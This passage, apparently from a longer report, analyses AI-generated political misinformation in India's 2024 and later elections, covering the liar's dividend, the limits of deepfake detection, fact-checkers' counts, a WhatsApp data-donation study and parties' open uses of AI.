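Two weeks before the row over Shah's speech, the BJP made a worse mistake with a video of one of its own candidates. Dinesh Lal Yadav, a film actor known as Nirahua, was the MP for Azamgarh in Uttar Pradesh. In an interview, he said that Modi and the state's chief minister, Yogi Adityanath, had done their part to curb unemployment by not having children. The president of the Congress youth wing posted the video on 15 April. Yadav and Amit Malviya, who ran the BJP's online operation, both called it a deepfake.

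Yadav did give the interview. Soham Shah (2024) reported in *Video of BJP's Dinesh Lal Yadav blaming population growth for unemployment* for Logically Facts that a local journalist, Santosh Kushwaha, had filmed it on 13 April. DT Next's *MP attributes job creation to leaders' 'abstinence'* reported that the person who made the video also shared a screen recording of its metadata, the technical information a camera stores with a file. People can alter metadata, so the full interview and a named journalist are better evidence.

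BOOM also concluded that the footage was real, in *Video Of BJP's Nirahua Is Not A Deepfake*, by Swasti Chatterjee (2024). A BOOM summary adds that the Congress youth leader's version had Yadav's remarks in a different order. The BJP could fairly have complained about that edit, but instead it denied that the remarks were real.

This is an example of the liar's dividend, in which someone dismisses a genuine recording as an AI fake. They can do so in one post without evidence, while fact-checkers must find the person who filmed the event and compare the recordings. Detectors help little because they can miss fakes, so finding no sign of AI doesn't prove that a clip is genuine.

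The liar's dividend also grows when a party or newspaper calls an ordinary edit a deepfake, because this makes AI fakes seem more common than they are and later false denials a little more believable. The BJP's complaint about the Shah video was not itself an example of the liar's dividend, since the video was misleading.

It is hard to know how much Yadav gained. BOOM and Logically Facts both published their findings on the day of the denial, but Alt News found that several outlets, including WION and the Hindi newspaper Hindustan, had run stories based on Malviya's post. The OECD's monitor picked up similar coverage, and the OECD lists the genuine interview as an AI incident under the title *Deepfake Video of BJP MP Sparks Political Controversy and Legal Action* (2024).

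### What the detectors still miss

Raina wrote in 2024 that detection tools had more trouble with AI-generated speech than with video, especially when the speech was mixed with background noise or music. In *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake*, an expert who examined the video for the British fact-checker Full Fact said that almost every fake of that sort had a music track to hide the poor quality of the cloned voice. That music can therefore also make the fake harder for software to detect.

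A single score for a whole audio file can miss speech that is only partly synthetic. If a clip contains twenty seconds of real speech and five of cloned speech, the score may come out low. Some tools can pick out the altered part, as Hive did with Khan's video. More recently, the Indian cybersecurity organisation CyberPeace, in *Digitally Manipulated Video Misrepresents Surinder Choudhary's Remarks on PM Modi*, used a tool called Aurigin that flagged a politician's voice as partially AI-generated. The result is useful, but one clip can't show how often the tool is wrong.

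Vatsa told Rebelo that most deepfake research concentrated on English, which he thought had limited the number of sophisticated fakes in Hindi and other Indian languages. The focus on English can also hurt detection, because developers need real and cloned speech in a language to train a detector for it. Shadma Shaikh reported in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* (December 2025) that detection tools were still inconsistent across languages. Factly's Rakesh Dubbudu told her that existing tools couldn't prove that a clip of less than ten seconds was synthetic, and that his team was seeing more clips that short.

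In 2025 WITNESS reported that some of the most advanced detection tools had failed to give reliable results in 36% of the cases it analysed. The causes it cited included heavy compression, which discards detail to make files smaller, and a lack of representative training data. Compression is a particular problem in India, where many suspect clips travel through WhatsApp. People probably sought expert help with the harder clips, so the failure rate for all suspected fakes may be lower.

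The technology group Tattle, which worked on a public dataset of the DAU's cases, also reports in *What is the DAU* (2026) that some clips remained difficult to classify because detectors gave contradictory results. None of these sources tested the same tools on the same clips in 2024 and again later, so they can't show whether detection has improved. A detector might now do well on the voice clones of 2024 but still do poorly on new ones, because the software that makes them has improved too.

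## How much of the misinformation was made with AI

Nazakat told Nyariki (2024), in *How India's Shakti project fact-checked the largest election in history at scale*, that 2% of the content Shakti checked was AI-generated, "far less than we expected". Images and videos made up 86% of the content, so most of the false images and videos were not made with AI.

Two fact-checkers published their own counts. Jacob found 12 AI items among BOOM's election fact-checks, nine of them voice clones and three deepfakes. Logically Facts found eight over a slightly longer period.

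| Fact-checker | Period in 2024 | AI items | Election fact-checks | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakti | About three months | About 130 | More than 6,600 | 2% | Nyariki |
| BOOM | 1 March to 31 May | 12 | 258 | 4.7% | Jacob |
| Logically Facts | 1 February to 4 June | 8 | 224 | 3.6% | Logically Facts |

The figure of 130 for Shakti is based on the assumption that the 2% applies to the whole total. That total probably includes translations, so a dozen fakes that each appeared in eleven languages could account for the 130.

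Logically Facts found eight AI items and would have found ten at BOOM's rate, so the difference between their percentages amounts to only two items. The two organizations also debunked several of the same clips, including the Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh videos, so adding their counts would count those fakes twice.

Old or unrelated footage was far more common than AI-made misinformation. It accounted for 43% of the fact-checks by both BOOM (111) and Logically Facts (97). One video showed a man throwing part of a voting machine to the floor during a 2023 state election in Karnataka, and people shared it as a scene from 2024. BOOM also counted 53 cases of cropped, morphed or otherwise manipulated material. The Quint's *Election Fact-Check Analysis*, which covers 110 articles from 18 April to 4 June, gives no AI count but concludes that deepfakes and AI tools played no significant part.

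Vatsa, whose department built the Itisaar detector, expected to process between 50,000 and 100,000 deepfakes, Jacob reported, but only 800 to 1,000 arrived in three months, at most 2% of his forecast. These counts don't give AI's share of the election's misinformation, because nobody knows the total. Several people may also have submitted the same clip.

### What the counts leave out

Fact-checkers don't take a random sample of what people share, and Logically Facts warned that its editorial criteria might have skewed its figures. The figures could overstate AI's share if editors favoured AI fakes because they were new and readers were curious about them, or understate it if editors dropped clips they couldn't prove were synthetic. A fake too convincing to arouse suspicion would not be counted.

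Fact-checkers also count each claim once, whether a few hundred people saw it or several million. They see a message from a private WhatsApp group only if someone forwards it to them.

Because WhatsApp messages are private, Chauchard and Garimella (2026) asked users to donate their data for *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*. According to a summary in Fabio Giglietto's online research notes, 3,547 people took part in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh, a large, mainly Hindi-speaking state. Software on their phones removed identifying details and blurred faces. The donations covered about 6,500 groups and contained 5.5 million messages, including 2.1 million images, from March to July 2024.

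The researchers took a random tenth of the images, or about 210,000. An AI model, Gemma 3, first picked out those that might be synthetic. A second model, GPT-4o, checked that selection, and human experts then reviewed the 3,158 images that remained. The experts judged 0.7% of the sample, or roughly 1,500 images, to be AI-generated, so they seem to have rejected about half of those they reviewed.

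The first model had also missed some AI images. To estimate how many, the researchers tested it on images whose origin they knew and checked a selection of those it had discarded. It caught 98% of the test images from the generator Stable Diffusion XL but only 49% of those from FLUX.1, whose output is more photorealistic. Correcting for the misses raised the estimate to about 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 1.8%. The original and corrected estimates imply that the model caught a little under two-thirds of the AI images. The researchers sensibly treat 1.1% as a lower bound, since the model was most likely to miss the images most likely to fool a person.

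Most of the AI images were harmless. About 67% were what the researchers call phatic, meaning greetings, devotional pictures and other things people send to keep in touch. Another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political, or about four in every 10,000 of all images, AI-made or not. Misinformation was rare and included bogus health claims and flattering pictures of infrastructure. Of the few partisan AI images, 84% favoured the BJP.

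Chauchard and Garimella's 1.1% is the share of AI images among all images, including family photographs, while Shakti's 2% is the share of AI items among claims that somebody had thought worth checking. Garimella himself conflated the two measures during the election. He said that "maybe 1% of the content we have seen" was AI-generated, then called this a very small percentage of misinformation, according to Interaksyon's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

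An earlier study in Uttar Pradesh also found that 1% of the messages it examined were made with AI, or about 19 of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. The study followed 500 mobile internet users (Gupta and Mathews, 2024, *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections*). Because many people had forwarded these messages, the result is more informative about what people saw.

The larger study, by Chauchard and Garimella, covers only one northern state, so it leaves out Tamil Nadu, where parties had used AI to recreate dead leaders on video. It also covers only images, so it could not have found voice clones such as the fake phone call between Swati Maliwal and Dhruv Rathee. Nine of the 12 AI items that BOOM debunked were voice clones.

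### Why there were so few

Vatsa blamed cost and language, telling BOOM that few people had the money and dedicated teams needed to make convincing deepfakes in Hindi or other Indian languages. Gupta and Mathews also point to language models' poor performance in local languages.

Language can't be the whole explanation, because AI images were also rare and an image doesn't need language. Campaigns were also already using cloned voices in Indian languages. Cost may have held back polished video, but voice clones were cheap. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones from ElevenLabs after it introduced a fee of one dollar a month. The main deterrent was probably that paying linked people to an account in their own name, since almost anyone making political fakes could afford a dollar.

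Chauchard and Garimella argue that cheapfakes were both cheaper and more persuasive, because viewers distrusted the glossy look of AI pictures. In their data, AI images were less likely than others to get WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label. This is consistent with their argument, but most of the AI images were greetings and religious art, so a fair test would compare them with ordinary images of the same kind. The Amit Shah video is better evidence that AI was unnecessary, because a simple edit caused a national row.

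Daepp and colleagues put more weight on fear of legal trouble and a damaged reputation. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India. The 37 in India, interviewed in June 2024, included political consultants, influencers, AI entrepreneurs and fact-checkers. Several founders of AI companies said they had turned down unethical requests because of the legal risk. One of them, Divyendra Singh Jadoun, put a visible watermark on his work. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said he would get no more work if people caught him doing something shady.

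People with a business to protect have an obvious reason to tell researchers they are careful. The explanation also doesn't fit anonymous accounts well, as Daepp and colleagues accept. But BOOM's figures for 2024 give it some support. BOOM counted 108 AI items among its 1,291 fact-checks. AI items made up 3.9% of the fact-checks about the Lok Sabha election (12 of 307) and 9.8% of the rest (96 of 984).

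The same tools and languages were available for both, so something about elections must have made AI less attractive. Fake investment schemes accounted for 14 of the AI items and health scams for 12. Daepp and colleagues point out that scammers are already breaking the law, so a deepfake adds little to their risk. Scammers may also need AI more, because there is no old footage of a billionaire recommending their trading platform, while someone spreading a rumour about voting machines can reuse plenty of old clips. I suspect both reasons mattered, but I can't separate their effects using these figures.

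### What campaigns did with AI

Much of the AI content in the campaign came from the parties themselves and made no false claims, so it was not what fact-checkers were looking for. According to Gupta and Mathews, Indian parties reportedly expected before the election to spend $50 million on AI-generated content. That would have been about eight cents for each person who voted.

In Rajasthan, BJP volunteers received WhatsApp videos of a party leader greeting each of them by name, with a cloned voice and matching lip movements. Parties used AI for personalised phone calls, and Bhashini, an AI tool, translated Modi's speeches for other language groups. The Communist Party of India (Marxist) used AI to help its ageing former leader Buddhadeb Bhattacharya address voters. Congress put Modi's face on a singer in a music video that called Modi a thief. Modi shared a video someone had made of him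 dancing in place of the rapper Lil Yachty and praised the creativity, according to Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (2024).

Daepp and colleagues sort such portrayals by whether they flatter or attack their subject and whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden. They call an obvious, flattering one a "soft fake", such as a clone of a candidate's voice singing a pop song. An "auth fake" is a speech that a candidate has authorised someone to dub, and a "deep roast" is an obvious parody of an opponent. They keep "deepfake" for hidden attacks. The Khan video is hard to classify by that definition because it misled viewers by making Khan appear to support Congress, not by insulting him.

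The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said that his team had deliberately made one image cartoonish so that nobody would take it for real, but that it still got the message across. Such an image could influence voters even though a fact-checker would have nothing to correct in it.

Some uses of AI left fact-checkers even less to find, because they made persuasion easier without requiring a false statement. An influencer described using ChatGPT to vary the captions on coordinated posts, because fact-checkers and journalists noticed when hundreds of accounts posted identical text. Campaigners also used AI to tailor videos to viewers' caste and occupation. Shrivastav, who is from northern India, could run operations elsewhere because local staff sent him ChatGPT translations.

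*Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* presents AI as a net benefit to democracy, largely because of uses that the people portrayed had agreed to. Voters do benefit from hearing a speech in their own language. The benefit of the Rajasthan videos is more doubtful. The leader had agreed to them, but a volunteer might still have thought that the leader had recorded the greeting himself.

### Reach and votes

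The counts from 2024 mostly measure prevalence (how common AI items were), which can be very different from reach (how many people saw them). The clearest Indian example comes from the 2026 state election in Assam. DAHRD, a foundation based in the Netherlands, found 432 AI-generated posts on Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and early April 2026. They had more than 45 million views, according to *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026). One Instagram account, Politooons, published 102 of the posts and received 88% of the views. The number of people reached may be smaller than the number of views, since one person can watch several videos or the same one twice.

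The effect on votes is even harder to establish. Many of the Assam posts attacked the Congress leader Gaurav Gogoi, who lost his seat, but Rizwan writes that nobody can say with certainty whether they contributed to his defeat. In 2024 the fact-checkers counted articles, Chauchard and Garimella counted images, and Daepp and colleagues mainly interviewed experts, so none of them measured whether AI changed anyone's vote. A low share of AI content doesn't rule out an effect, because one well-timed fake in a close constituency could affect the result there while barely changing a national percentage. The $50 million of spending doesn't show that the campaigns benefited, either.

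### Counts since 2024

*BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) counted 219 AI items among 1,067 fact-checks, or 20.5%, up from 8.35% in 2024. The number of AI items had risen only slightly between 2023 and 2024, from 97 to 108.

Some of that increase was "AI slop", low-effort synthetic material that people post to attract clicks, such as pictures of foreign celebrities at the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival. Slop made up 78 of the items, but the other 141 still exceeded the total for 2024. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians, many of which appeared around India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025. Alt News recorded a steeper rise, from seven AI items in 2024 to 39 in 2025, but it gives no total for calculating a share.

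Fact-checkers in other countries saw a similar pattern. In Brazil, AI content rose from 4.6% of Lupa's fact-checks in 2024 to 25% in 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *A study shows growth in AI use for political content* (2026). By October 2026, AI fakes were nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checked in Britain, according to its report *What’s the harm?* (2026).

The best election for comparison is the 2025 Bihar state election. Nine of BOOM's 77 fact-checks on it, about 12%, concerned deepfakes of political leaders, compared with 4.7% for all AI items in the Lok Sabha election. The full AI share in Bihar was probably higher, because the nine don't include other items such as an AI-edited video of the actor Manoj Bajpayee. But nine is a small number, and Bihar is one state. Chowdhury gives no AI count for the 32 fact-checks on Delhi's election that year.

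The rise makes cost look more important than it did in 2024. The tools improved and became easier to use, while the law on deepfakes did not become more permissive. In Bihar, BOOM found a party team making its own AI memes and animated advertisements with free software and seven or eight video editors. A member of the team estimated that they reached nearly 70 million people a month, though that figure deserves some suspicion.

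Parties also became bolder about publishing attacks made with AI under their own names. In September 2025 the BJP in Assam posted a video of an imagined future in which Muslims had taken over the state. Alt News reported that it had about five million views before the party deleted it. Hardly anyone could have mistaken the video for news footage, so an AI detector would not have helped.

In February 2026 the government began requiring platforms to label synthetic content. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* describes at least 19 unlabelled AI videos from January to April, in the campaigns for Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the DMK, a party in Tamil Nadu, shared several of them. Some of the videos only advertised a manifesto. The Quint's team found the videos by searching for AI content,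 so the count can't be used to estimate AI's share of election misinformation. Rizwan's review of the same elections doesn't give a share either.
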